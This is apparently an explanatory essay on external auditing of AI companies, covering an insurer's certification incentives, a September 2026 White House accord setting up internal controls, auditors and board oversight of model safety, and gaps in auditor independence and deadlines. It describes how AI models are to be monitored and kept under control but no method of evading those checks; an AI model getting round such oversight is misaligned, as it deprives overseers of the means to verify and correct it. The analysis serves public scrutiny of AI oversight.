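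Quarterly tests are better than annual ones. If a vendor releases a new version every two months, starting on January 1, a tester who comes at the start of each quarter sees four of the year's six versions, while an annual auditor sees one. Catching the other two would require a re-audit trigger.

AIUC's business gives it mixed incentives. An insurer loses money when a certified agent causes an expensive accident, so it has a good reason to make the tests hard. But it can also charge for the certificate, and a test that most vendors fail would be difficult to sell. Insurance also covers only some kinds of harm. A rejected job applicant who never learns that an agent made the decision won't make a claim, so the insurer has little financial reason to test for that kind of harm.

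### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies are Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks they agreed to:

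- **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use.
- **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls work.
- **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

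The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The companies presented the accord as a first step. *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (The Hitavada, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it "a start" and said the aim was to give the public and customers confidence that the technology works as intended. That may well be sincere, but the signatories also benefit if a promise of outside audits makes legislators less eager to pass new laws, especially as each company can choose its own auditor.

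Desai, who runs the assurance firm Schellman, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Under those terms, a firm could help a developer design its safety controls and then judge whether they work. It could also agree to examine only the areas where it expected good results, and customers might take the report as an endorsement of the whole system.

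On December 3, members of the government's AI task force met the six companies and agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
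| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

The companies therefore have to hire their auditors up to a month before they have to finish the standards for the controls the auditors will assess. An auditor who followed ISAE 3000 would have to check that the criteria were suitable before accepting the work, which would be hard if nobody had written them yet. The companies will also write those standards themselves. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement, which refers to "minimum internal standards" and to hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring is a different job from assessing whether controls work, and a company could hire a different kind of firm for each.

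Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Suppose one developer pays a small firm $300,000 to test a public chatbot for three weeks, which would be AAL-1 at best. Another gives a group of specialists a year, access to its internal systems and the right to interview anyone. Both developers have kept the promise, because both hired an external auditor by December 31. If the small firm reports in February that it found no serious problems and the specialists report in December that they found 12, the more careful developer will look worse.

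Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of assessors' work, and she also sees a place for accreditation. These rules would favor Schellman, which already sells accredited AI assurance, over a small research group that is skilled at breaking models but has never applied for accreditation. Desai acknowledges that both kinds of expertise are needed, because technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence. A rule that required accreditation for the firm leading the audit, but let it bring in unaccredited specialists, would keep those research groups involved.

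The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, so they could still fix many of these difficulties without a new law. They could bar anyone who designed or sold a company's controls from auditing them, set a deadline for the report, and require it to state the level of assurance and list everything the auditor asked to see but did not get to see. They could write these rules without knowing what next year's models will be able to do.
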